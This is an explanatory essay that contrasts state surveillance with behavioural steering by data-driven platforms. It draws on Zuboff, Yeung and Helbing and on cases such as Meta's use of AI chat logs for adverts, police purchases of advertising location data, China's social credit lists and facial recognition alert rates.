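# Big Manipulator versus Big Brother: how behavioural steering by data-driven systems differs from state surveillance

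## Watching people and steering them: the two kinds of control

State surveillance and behavioural steering both use data about people to control what they do. In state surveillance, for example, police mount a camera over a shopping street, software compares each passing face with a list of wanted people, and officers stop anyone it matches. In behavioural steering, a video app records how long each user watches each clip, uses that record to estimate which clip will keep that user from leaving, and plays it next.

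Both systems collect data on people who mostly give it no thought, and both change what some of those people do. The camera's influence depends on officers who can stop, fine or arrest people, and without that power it would only count faces. Nobody can punish a user for closing the video app, so whatever influence it has does not depend on punishment.

Critics have long used the name Big Brother, after the ruler in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), for surveillance by cameras and wiretaps. Dirk Helbing, a physicist turned social scientist at ETH Zurich, proposed the name Big Manipulator for the kind of control the video app exerts. The two names imply different theories of how power over behaviour works. Somebody who applies the wrong theory will look for the wrong evidence, for example by searching a video app for threats it doesn't contain.

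### Five terms

Surveillance means systematically collecting information about people to identify, judge or control them. Profiling means inferring a person's traits, state or likely behaviour from data about them. A police risk score and a video app's prediction of what someone will watch next are both profiles. Steering means using data to adjust the information, offers and messages that reach people in order to change what they do. Benn and Lazar, of the Australian National University, use a near-equivalent term, "Automated Influence", for targeted interventions that AI systems deliver after analysing people's data.

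Steering can be harmless. Manipulation is steering that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons, though scholars dispute where it begins. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, count an online influence as manipulation when it is covert and when it targets and exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. An ordinary satellite navigation system does neither, because the driver has asked for directions and knows the system is giving them.

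Coercion means changing what people do by threatening them or removing their acceptable options. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, discusses a gunman who demands "your money or your life" and a drinker who takes the last seat at a bar. Each leaves somebody with fewer options, but only the gunman coerces, because the latecomer at the bar still has acceptable options, such as standing or drinking elsewhere.

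### The Big Brother picture

In Orwell's novel, Party members live with a telescreen, a wall set that broadcasts propaganda while picking up the sound and sight of the room. The Thought Police may not be watching every set at once, but Winston Smith, the main character, cannot tell when they are watching his. He therefore keeps his face calm and guards his words as though they always were.

In the late eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a circular prison with cells around the rim and an inspector's lodge at the centre. Blinds let the inspector see out and kept the prisoners from seeing in. The French philosopher Michel Foucault based a theory on the design in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). A prisoner who knows that somebody may be looking, and can never check, begins to supervise himself, so the lodge can stand empty. Foucault thought that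 schools, barracks, hospitals and factories worked on much the same principle.

The argument is that people know somebody may be observing them, but not when, and expect a penalty if they are seen doing something forbidden. They therefore behave at all times as if the observer were there, and a handful of guards can do the work of hundreds. People are deterred only if they know they may be watched, so a secret wiretap deters nobody. It can still help police find and arrest someone, which is a more direct form of control.

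For both Foucault and Orwell, fear is only the start of control. Foucault's prisoner ends up with habits that no longer depend on fear, and Orwell's Party wants Winston to love Big Brother as well as obey. A regime of this kind cares a great deal about what people think and feel, and the newer theory differs on this point.

### The rival picture

In *Big other* (2015), Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, used the name "Big Other" for what she described as a "distributed and largely uncontested new expression of power". She chose the name as an answer to Orwell's Big Brother, and her main case was Google.

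Zuboff (2019), in *What Is Surveillance Capitalism?*, describes companies that collect more data on their users than they need to improve their service. They turn the excess, which she calls "behavioral surplus", into predictions of what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers and other businesses. Competition to predict well drives them to gather more data, then more varied and intimate data. Eventually they find that the surest way to predict behaviour is to intervene and shape it. In Nesta's *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, she says data scientists describe this last step as a move from "monitoring" to "actuation". One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game that led players to restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits.

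Zuboff, who writes that "there is no brother here of any kind", thinks the Orwell comparison does harm because people who misunderstand the threat will defend themselves in the wrong way. Totalitarian states worked through violence and sought to possess the whole person. Platforms use what she calls "instrumentarian power" to modify behaviour, and are indifferent to what people believe so long as they click, buy or turn up.

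Zuboff's evidence for the strength of this power is thin. Much of it is what people in the trade said about their own products. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, for example, said that the technology can make people do things, even if only five percent of them. His job gives him every reason to think so, and Zuboff reports no trial behind the remark. Her list of techniques also mixes steering with coercion. It includes timing a "buy" button to the end of a run, when the runner feels good, which is steering, but also shutting down a car's engine when an insurance payment is late, which is coercion, and the driver knows exactly why the car will not start. Still, her account remains in use. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025) applies it to chatbots that behave like people.

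Yeung, a legal scholar, approached the same systems through the study of regulation, where researchers divide any system of control into gathering information, setting a standard, and changing behaviour to meet it. She starts from the "nudge", which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define as a design that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". A cafeteria nudges people when it puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Yeung also counts speed humps as nudges, with the weakness that they slow ambulances along with everyone else.

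Google Maps directs each driver using live data on the car's position and the traffic, and it calculates a new route when the driver ignores a turn. Yeung calls this kind of nudging a "hypernudge". It continuously adjusts what a person sees in response to their behaviour and to trends across the population. It also sends data back to the designer for other uses, and a single change can reach millions of people at once. Yeung contrasts this with the panopticon. Older surveillance relied on people's discomfort at not knowing who was watching, whereas hypernudging is closer to seduction, and she judges it more powerful. Her article is conceptual and contains no measurements to test that judgement.

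The contrast between Big Brother and Big Manipulator seems to come from Helbing, though somebody may have used the phrase before him. In January 2015, Helbing (2015), in *The Digital Society*, imagined a "Magic Wand", an information system with such detailed knowledge of people that a government or a company could manage their decisions by personalising what they read. That April, in a footnote, Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, separated "dictatorships based on surveillance", or Big Brother, from "manipulatorships", or Big Manipulator. He rated manipulative technologies as probably the most dangerous of those he discussed, because people might not notice the attempt to manipulate them.

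Helbing and eight co-authors, including the economist Bruno Frey and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, then took the warning to a wide public. Their manifesto came out in German in 2015 and in English in February 2017, as Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) warn that "big nudging", the combination of big data with nudging, might tempt a government to manage its citizens without democratic procedure.

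Two of their claims are hard to reconcile. They write that people "are being remotely controlled ever more successfully", but later that manipulative technologies are "only partly effective". They also expect big nudging to fail as policy, because society is too complex for anybody to know in advance which behaviour to push. A more modest version of their warning still holds. A clumsy tool that a few people apply to everybody can do a lot of damage without controlling anyone's mind.

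Satellite navigation, Yeung's chief illustration of hypernudging, also appears in the manifesto. Helbing sees it as a model of good help because the user switches it on, sets the destination and picks among the routes. The two views are compatible, since navigation is steering in the full sense but the driver has chosen where to go, whereas a video app that optimises for time spent steers users towards a goal the company set.

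### How the two differ

| | Surveillance ("Big Brother") | Steering ("Big Manipulator") |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | In the classic picture, a state with police and courts | In the classic picture, a company with a platform and advertisers |
| What the data are for | Identifying people and judging what they have done | Predicting what a person will respond to |
| How behaviour changes | People fear a penalty and hold back | People meet a different selection of posts, offers or prompts, and choose differently |
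| Whether the subject knows | Deterrence works only if people know that somebody may be watching | People may know that the service collects data, but seldom what it has adjusted for them |
| What resistance looks like | Hiding, encrypting, staying away, protesting, going to court | Noticing, switching off personalisation, changing or leaving the service |
| What success looks like | The forbidden act does not happen, or police find the person | More people click, buy, stay or vote as the operator wished than would have done so anyway |

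The row on knowledge is the most useful one in practice. Publicity helps deterrence, which is why shops put up signs about their cameras, but it may make a nudge less effective. Yeung imagines a cafeteria manager who posts a notice at the door explaining that the healthy dishes stand in front so that more customers will take them. The notice might remove the manipulation, but it would probably also weaken the effect; she cites the philosopher Luc Bovens, who held that such mechanisms "work best in the dark". An auditor can therefore get a rough idea of which kind of control a system uses by asking whether its operator would gain or lose from announcing exactly what it does. The test is only rough because police also watch in secret when they want to catch people rather than deter them.

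Success is harder to measure than it appears in the table. A street may be free of crime for reasons unrelated to the camera, and a customer who buys the shoes may have already planned to buy them. In both cases, measuring success requires finding out what would have happened without the system. For steering, the effect is called uplift, which is how much a message or design changes the chance that a person acts, compared with not using it.

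### Either actor can use either method

Governments and companies can each watch people or steer them, which gives four combinations of actor and method. The names "Big Brother" and "Big Manipulator" suggest that governments watch and companies steer, and often they do. But *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) points out that governments can also manipulate their citizens for the sake of security and order. *Big data, bigger dilemmas* (2015) describes how corporations use people's data for targeted advertising, politicians for targeted campaigns and government agencies for monitoring.

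| | Watching | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| State | A police camera that checks faces against a list | A public-service platform that fits its prompts to each resident's profile |
| Company | An employer that monitors workers through their computers and disciplines the slow ones | A video app that picks the next clip to keep the user from leaving |

State surveillance can extend far beyond one camera. Helbing and his co-authors cite Karma Police, a British secret service programme for screening internet use on a vast scale, which became public in 2015. They also describe a Chinese "Citizen Score" that would determine people's loans, jobs and travel visas. That description relies on press reports of the time, which overstated what China had actually built, so it is better to treat it as an account of what they feared.

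Zuboff's own work provides some of the best evidence that companies watch people. Lucas recalls in *The Surveillance Business* that her earlier book on computerised workplaces examined how managers used the electronic record of work to monitor their staff in pursuit of "panoptic power". Her objection to the Big Brother comparison is about Google and Facebook, not a denial that companies watch and punish people. An employer who can dismiss people is much like Bentham's inspector.

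Steering by the state gets less attention, perhaps because it is usually well meant. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the familiar example of public bodies that nudge people towards healthy eating, for example by placing fruit and vegetables at eye level in supermarkets. This treats every shopper alike and uses no personal data, so it does not count as steering as defined above. But *Data management for platform-mediated public services* (2019) describes how a government that links records from many services into detailed profiles can fit its cues to individuals' vulnerabilities, which leaves them less chance of making an informed choice. Even if the aim is the public good, a citizen cannot switch to another government as easily as a customer can switch to another shop.

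The best-known case of company steering is a 2012 Facebook experiment. Sunstein recounts in *Manipulation* that the company altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words, to see whether the mood of the users' own posts would change. It did, but only very slightly. The users did not know about the experiment, and nobody had threatened them.

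Steering by companies does not necessarily leave the user worse off. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, a paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, models a platform that offers products to a user who learns their quality slowly. Some products have a "glossiness" that makes them look better than they are, and AI lets the platform learn which ones. The user gains from the platform's knowledge if the gloss wears off quickly and loses if it lasts, even though the platform uses the same method in both cases.

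The grid sorts uses of data, and one system can use its data in several ways. Zuboff notes in the Nesta interview that the search histories Google keeps are also available to intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. If the police get a video app's logs, the same data that helps the app steer its viewers also helps the state watch them.

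## Deciding whether a system watches, steers or does both

Because one system can use its data in several ways, it is easier to ask five questions, in order, about each use. The answers may differ between uses, so it is often pointless to ask whether the system as a whole watches or steers.

### The five questions

1. What does the system collect, and can anyone tie it to a person? Leaving out names settles little. Phones carry an advertising ID, a code that lets marketers recognise the same device from one app to the next. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation by a University of Toronto research group, quotes the US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as finding that these codes "offer no anonymity in the marketplace", because many businesses link them to names, addresses and phone numbers. If nobody can make the link, the system is not watching individuals,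 though it may still steer a crowd.

2. Who uses the output, an official or a program that alters what the person meets? "Official" here covers anybody who can decide something about the person, such as a police officer, a manager or a visa clerk. Software sometimes stands in for the official, for instance when a booking site refuses a sale to somebody on a list. The thing to look for is whether the output passes judgement on the person or selects what to put in front of them.

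3. Does the person's environment change as a result? An auditor can often check this directly by opening two accounts with different histories and comparing the posts, prices or offers that appear. A camera that matches faces leaves the street as it was for everyone the police don't stop.

4. What happens to someone who acts otherwise? A viewer who skips the clip gets another clip. A worker who ignores the productivity target may lose the job. If there is a penalty, or if refusing leaves no acceptable option, the system relies on coercion, whatever else it does.

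5. Would it still work if the person knew? This comes last because its meaning depends on the other answers. Where a penalty exists, it separates deterring people from catching them. Where there is no penalty, an effect that survives full disclosure is probably ordinary help or persuasion. An effect that disclosure would destroy is a reason to look for manipulation, though not proof of it. The answer is usually a guess until somebody runs the test.

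An official at the second question and a penalty at the fourth point to surveillance. A program and no penalty point to steering.

### Five systems

| System | What does it collect, and can anyone tie it to a person? | Who uses the output? | Does the environment change? | What happens to someone who acts otherwise? | Would it work if the person knew? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Faces of all passers-by; a match gives a name | Police officers | No | A wanted person faces a stop, perhaps arrest | Yes as a deterrent, less well as a trap | Surveillance |
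| Personalised video feed | Views, likes and follows, under an account | A ranking program | Yes, clip by clip | Nothing | Largely, since many users know the outline | Steering |
| Personalised pricing | Purchases, browsing and location, under an account or device | A pricing program | Yes, the price | They go without or buy elsewhere | Probably less well | Steering, if the price is meant to change the decision |
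| Monitoring of employees | Keystrokes, screen activity or movements, under a name | A manager | Usually not | A warning, lost pay or dismissal | Yes, and it often depends on that | Surveillance; both, if the software also hands out the work |
| Chat logs used for advertising | Questions, replies and feedback, under an account | A program that picks adverts and posts | Yes | Nothing | For most adverts, yes | Steering |

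The facial recognition row stays the same however often the software misidentifies people, although errors matter a great deal to the people who are stopped. The feed is also a clear case. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a program that gathers public posts, predicts which ones a user will engage with, and uses those predictions to choose and order the posts.

Personalised pricing is harder to classify because a shop can use the same estimate of what a customer will pay in two ways. It can steer a shopper who is about to leave by offering a discount, hoping for a sale that would not otherwise happen. It can also raise the price for a shopper who will buy anyway, which may be unfair but doesn't change the shopper's behaviour. If people cannot do without the product, as with compulsory car insurance, walking away is not an acceptable option and the price works more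 like coercion.

An employer who monitors workers also starts to steer them when the software acts on its own measurements. A manager who reads a weekly chart of keystrokes is watching. An employer whose program gives the fastest drivers the best routes the next morning is doing both, because the program changes the conditions each driver works under and the possibility of dismissal remains.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the largest current example of a company using chat logs for advertising. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts and adverts they see. More than a billion people were using Meta AI every month at the time. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and adverts for boots.

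Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people adverts, but it makes no such promise about recommended posts in its announcement. Chats on WhatsApp do not affect the other apps unless the user has linked the accounts. Users can adjust their advertising preferences, but TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* reported that they cannot opt out of the policy itself. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell the chatbot about a user, including messages they share, so a friend's conversation can add to the record of somebody who has never used the chatbot.

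The hiking advert easily passes the disclosure test, since a person who knows why the boots appeared may still want them. Adverts that draw on debt or loneliness may not pass, and neither topic is on Meta's list of exclusions. For example, a quick-loan advert shown to somebody who has just confided that they cannot pay the rent might well be less effective if the person knew why it had appeared. Only tests with controlled accounts could establish whether Meta's system detects such moments.

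The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, has since asked the FTC to suspend the practice. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight* relies partly on an existing FTC order that forbids Meta from misrepresenting how far it keeps user information confidential. EPIC points out that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but did not disclose the advertising use until October 2025. By November 2026, Montana's attorney general was leading a multi-state investigation into Muse, a Meta AI agent that connects to a user's other apps. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), the investigation followed reports that Muse had profiled users and shown some of them other people's bank balances. Muse is separate from the advertising policy, and the reports remain allegations.

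### Advertising data that governments buy

Each time an app shows an advert, an auction lasting less than a second decides which one. The auction sends the user's data to dozens or hundreds of marketing firms, and the losing bidders receive it too. Citizen Lab's researchers estimate that an average European's data is broadcast this way a few hundred times a day. Data also comes from tracking code that app makers build into games, weather apps and dating apps. Data brokers collect from both sources and resell the records, which typically contain an advertising ID, a time, a location and sometimes age, gender and interests. By the five questions, the auction itself is steering, because a program reads a profile and picks an advert, and nobody is penalised for ignoring it.

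Webloc uses the same records for surveillance. Cobwebs Technologies, an Israeli company, introduced it in 2020, and the American company Penlink now sells it. The sales and contract documents that Citizen Lab obtained describe records from up to 500 million devices, going back up to three years. An investigator marks an area on a map and gets a list of the devices that were inside it. A heat map of one device's locations by day and night then shows where its owner works and lives. Penlink replied that Webloc holds only locations tied to device identifiers, from suppliers who obtain users' consent. Citizen Lab could not verify this or identify the suppliers.

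The advertising industry admits that much of this data is inaccurate. For an advertiser, a wrong record means a wasted advert. Citizen Lab argues that errors hardly matter for surveillance of a chosen target, as long as that person's device is in the data. That is true when the police already know whom they want to find, but errors matter much more to a person whose phone the data wrongly places near a burglary.

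From 2019 to 2021, Customs and Border Protection, a unit of the US Department of Homeland Security, ran a trial with advertising data, which became public when 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* reported on an internal document. In 2023 an internal Homeland Security report found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, and other units of the department had broken federal law when buying phone location data. ICE said it had stopped using such data, but it later bought licences for Webloc and a companion product, worth up to $2.3 million, for the year from September 2025. In early 2026 it was asking advertising-technology companies what else they could supply, according to PPC Land's *ICE wants ad tech companies to help with surveillance investigations*.

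The FBI also buys location data, as its director told senators in March 2026. The Washington Times (2026) contrasted this with his predecessor's statement to Congress in 2023 that the bureau was not then buying it. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) ran more than 300 searches on Webloc without a warrant, over 200 of them tied to active cases. In one arson case a prosecutor and a judge objected, and the agency had to get a court order for phone-mast records instead. *ATF stops using controversial Webloc phone tracking tool after scrutiny* (Tau and Richer, 2026) reported in June that the agency had cancelled the contract and said the tool did not meet its needs.

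Government agencies also buy access to personal data collected outside advertising. A data broker owned by the major US airlines sold the FBI, the Secret Service, ICE and others access to five billion ticket records, with names, itineraries and payment details, according to 404 Media's *Airlines Sell 5 Billion Plane Ticket Records to the Government*. After pressure from lawmakers, the broker said it would end the programme.

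In Tucson, Arizona, the uses spread quickly. Police bought the system for sex-trafficking investigations, then used it for burglaries, the theft of several thousand dollars' worth of cigarettes, and monitoring protests when presidential candidates visited. They identified who had been near a run of thefts by following phones to an apartment and a bar. Easier analysis may widen the uses further. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Faiza Patel (2026) warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a surveillance tool it could turn on Americans.

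Buyers outside the United States are harder to identify. Citizen Lab and the Hungarian journalist Szabolcs Panyi established that Hungarian domestic intelligence has used Webloc since at least 2022 and bought new licences in March 2026. They call it the first confirmed use of advertising data for surveillance in Europe. The researchers also sent 96 freedom-of-information requests to European authorities, and 39 British police forces would neither confirm nor deny holding information on Webloc. For *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), the European think tank Interface surveyed practitioners who oversee intelligence services in eleven democracies. All but one delegation said nobody informs them when an agency signs a new data contract, and none has binding power to block one. American intelligence agencies published their first report on such purchases in September 2026. Sherman's *Where Is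 Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (2026) calls on Congress to require the same of federal law enforcement.

When an agency searches Webloc, an official reads the results and the phone's owner still sees the same adverts as before. The search can lead to questioning, arrest or deportation, and a target who knew about it would leave the phone at home. This is surveillance meant to catch people, but it uses data that companies gathered to steer them. The courts have not settled whether the police need a warrant for such searches.

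### China's social credit system

China's social credit system does not give each citizen a unified score, although popular accounts describe one, fed by cameras and phones, that decides whether a person may travel or borrow. The "Citizen Score" that alarmed Helbing and his co-authors was of this kind. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the Berlin research institute MERICS, describes a patchwork of lists, rules and rating systems that officials apply unevenly, and calls it the least digitised of the country's technology-driven monitoring programmes. Alibaba's Sesame Credit is a rating run by a payment company, outside the official system. According to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, the national legislature had not enacted a social credit law as of January 2026.

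China does have blacklists, and the courts run the best-known one. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published the names and partly masked identity numbers of people who defy court rulings, typically by not paying what they owe. People on the list cannot buy air or high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, describes a debtor surnamed Gu who evaded the ban, took 25 trips abroad and paid with his parents-in-law's bank cards until a court convicted him. Chinese courts held 4,461 people criminally responsible for defying rulings in 2025. The court's enforcement department takes the falling number of names on the list in 2024 and 2025 as a sign that the policy works. That may be right, but the courts decide whom to list, so the figure alone cannot show whether debtors behave differently.

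Other lists deal largely with businesses. The central government's guidelines of March 2025 cut off seriously dishonest companies from government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings, according to Interesse's *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. The financial regulator adopted a three-year blacklist for severe violators, taking effect in October 2026, according to Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026). Listed parties can apply to have their records removed through Credit China, the public website that publishes them. New rules for this process, called credit repair, came into force in April 2026.

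Local schemes come closest to the popular picture. In a 2018 *Foreign Policy* article, the journalist Simina Mistreanu described Rongcheng, a city on the Shandong coast that started each adult resident with 1,000 points. A traffic ticket took off five points, and an award for something like a heroic act added 30. Residents did have a score, but it covered one city and followed a list of rewards and deductions.

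The court blacklist records a specific fact about a named person, a judge acts on it, and the debtor loses options. The court wants the listing to be public because exposure is part of the penalty. Every answer fits Big Brother, except that the court is judging an unpaid debt and doesn't need to know what the debtor thinks or watches. The system can still do harm. MERICS warned that "credit" could become an arbitrary term that officials use to justify disproportionate punishments, and a person listed by mistake can still be kept off trains.

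### A state that steers

China also provides a well-documented case of a state that steers people without threatening them. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts obtained leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in the south-east of the country. In a 2017 article in the *American Political Science Review*, they identified more than 43,000 social media posts that government workers had written as if they were the opinions of ordinary people. From these, they estimated that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year.

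The writers seldom argued with critics. They mostly praised the country and its revolutionary history, and they posted in bursts when people might protest. The three researchers interpret this as an attempt to change the subject. An office like this needs to know what the public is talking about, but it doesn't need to identify each reader. It changes what readers see, readers who scroll past face no penalty, and the posts would lose much of their value if they were labelled as the government's. The leaked emails are strong evidence of what the office did, but they can't show how many readers lost interest in a protest because of it.

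A government can steer people and watch them at the same time. Before Hungary's election of April 2026, observers from the Council of Europe reported "a distorted information space", "inflammatory propaganda" and state resources being used to benefit one party. Hungary's intelligence services had just renewed their Webloc licences, and the government had filed espionage charges against Panyi over his reporting on Russian influence in the campaign.

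### Two common errors

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) separates privacy, which mainly concerns access to personal data, from manipulation, which concerns what somebody does with the data afterwards. People who come to these systems from data protection tend to miss this distinction and treat steering as only a privacy problem. A video app could store every record on the user's own phone, sell nothing, delete everything on request and pass a strict privacy audit, yet still choose each clip to keep the user from leaving. The part of EPIC's complaint against Meta that concerns what the company told its users has a similar limit, because Meta could answer it by describing the practice accurately and still pick adverts from people's chats.

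Steering may not require much knowledge of the individual. In *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian argues that a prediction about a person only places them in a class whose members behave a certain way on average. An app can act on that classification without knowing the person's name. Privacy rules still help somewhat, since a company with less data predicts less well, but they don't settle what the company may do with its predictions.

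The opposite error is to treat every use of data as manipulation. A bank that refuses a loan because its model predicts a default has judged the applicant, perhaps unfairly, but it has told them the result and has not bypassed their own judgement. The same essay discusses "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme, reported in March 2025, that uses AI to review the social media posts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for alleged terrorist sympathies. A student who hears of it and deletes old posts is responding sensibly to a threat. A lawyer who treated this as manipulation would look for hidden persuasion, when the student needs to know what evidence the department holds and how to appeal.

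## Tracing how surveillance changes behaviour

Surveillance changes behaviour directly when officials stop or punish somebody, and indirectly when other people adjust because they think it could happen to them. For example, a student might delete old posts after hearing that officials are reading them. The indirect effect can reach far more people, but it is much harder to measure.

### From the camera to the crowd

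In live facial recognition, a camera first films everyone on a street. Software then converts each face into measurements, such as the distance between the eyes and the nose, and compares them with a watchlist, a file of people the police want to find. If a face is similar enough to one on the list, the software flags the match, which may be wrong, to an officer. The officer compares the pictures and decides whether to stop the person. Finally, people who have heard about the camera avoid the street or leave a knife at home.

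Linking records often adds the most power, because records that reveal little separately, such as the phone locations that police buy, can reveal a lot together. In *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, Karpa describes asking Americans about an imaginary government platform that combined facial recognition, video and official databases. Since then, he writes, Immigration and Customs Enforcement agents have begun scanning faces in the field with an app and pulling health records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

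The steps up to the officer's decision have to work in sequence. If nobody follows up the alerts, the system catches nobody, however good its cameras are. But people can change their behaviour in anticipation of being watched even if the other steps fail, because, like the prisoners in Bentham's panopticon, they can't tell whether anyone is watching.

### When people hold back

Economists who study crime describe deterrence with a simple inequality. A person refrains from a forbidden act when

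*p* × *L* > *B*

where *p* is the chance of being caught as the person sees it, *L* is the penalty and *B* is the benefit of the act. If the benefit is 10 and the penalty is 1,000, the person refrains when *p* × 1,000 is more than 10, which means that any believed chance above 1% is enough. People seldom do this sum, but it gives a rough idea of which way they will lean.

Publicity helps deterrence because *p* is the chance of being caught as people perceive it. People who think the chance is 0.1% expect a penalty of only 1 and go ahead, even if the real chance is 5%, while people who think it is 2% hold back even if the real chance is zero. A government can therefore gain from showing off a capability that it barely uses. In 2019 Kazakhstan told citizens to install a certificate that let the authorities decrypt their internet traffic. It was active for only about three weeks, but Karpa (2026),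 in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, argues that it showed the population what the government could do.

The inequality also explains the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful acts because they think they may be watched. Reading an encyclopedia article about a terrorist group might be worth 0.1 to a mildly curious person. If they imagine that it could lead to a police interview or a refused visa, which they count as a loss of 1,000, then believing the chance is one in 10,000 is enough to put them off. The effect should be strongest where people have little to gain from the act and only a vague idea of the risk.

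Punishing innocent people by mistake weakens deterrence because it gives people less reason to obey. The simple inequality applies only if people who obey are never punished. Otherwise, deterrence depends on the difference between the chance of punishment for those who commit the act and for those who don't. If offenders face a 3% chance and innocent people 2.5%, refraining lowers the expected penalty by only 5, which is less than the benefit of 10, so the offence is still worth committing.

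### How often the alerts are right

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of listed people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones (0.1% of 99,990), so 9 of 109 alerts, or about 8%, are right. Most alerts are false, despite the low false alarm rate, because there are 9,999 unlisted people for every listed one.

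Police forces now report far lower false alarm rates. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) records 962 arrests in London between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force scanned more than three million faces and had ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* gives figures for Sussex. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (June 2026) gives the results of a British Transport Police trial.

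| | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100,000 | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| London streets | Over 3 million | At least 962, if each arrest followed a correct alert | 10 | About 99% |
| Sussex | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 100% |
| London stations | Over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The false alarm rate at the London stations was almost the same as on the streets, about one in 330,000, but every alert at the stations was wrong because the system detected nobody on the list. So the share of correct alerts depends heavily on where police put the camera and whom they put on the list. A regulator who hears that a system is "99% accurate" should ask which of these figures the force means.

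The figures don't include the detection rate, which was 90% in the worked example. When the software misses a listed person, nobody records the mistake, so police have to measure the rate by putting volunteers on the list and sending them past the camera. Police can reduce false alerts by requiring a closer match, but the software will then miss more of the people they want.

Errors may also fall unevenly. Eight of London's ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Judging that claim requires knowing the ethnic mix of the people who walked past the cameras. If half of them were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 times, but if a quarter were, only about once in 2,400 times.

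South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that police in London made 1,010 arrests in 2025 from scans of more than 3.5 million faces, or about three arrests for every 10,000 scans. Big Brother Watch (2025) disputes that police mainly use the cameras to find serious wanted criminals. The force says those arrested included people suspected of rape and domestic abuse.

Facial recognition helps police catch people, but the evidence that it deters them is weaker. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports on a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts. Police made 173 arrests, and crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. Without a similar area that had no cameras, it is impossible to tell how much of this fall would have happened anyway. At the reported rate of one arrest every 35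 minutes, the cameras ran for only about 100 hours. They could still have deterred people who didn't know when they were on, but arresting wanted offenders might also have reduced crime without deterring anyone else.

### Wikipedia after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents revealed surveillance of internet traffic on a scale that few people had suspected. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney later wrote in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* that "we were all living in a mass surveillance experiment now".

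Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for the result in the monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles. The articles matched terrorism-related terms on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". They received about 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014, and average monthly views were 19.5% lower after June 2013 than before.

An average of this kind can't distinguish a sudden fall from a slow decline that was already under way. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after:

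views = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × month + *b*₂ × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + *b*₃ × months since June 2013

Here *b*₂ measures the sudden jump or drop, and *b*₃ measures any change in the slope. The sudden drop was over 30%. But views spiked enormously in two months because the list included the article on Hamas, which people looked up during the fighting in Gaza. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and the trend changed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000. Commentators sometimes confuse the sudden drop with the difference between the two averages, which was 20%. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, for example, describes a 20% drop "immediately following" the revelations.

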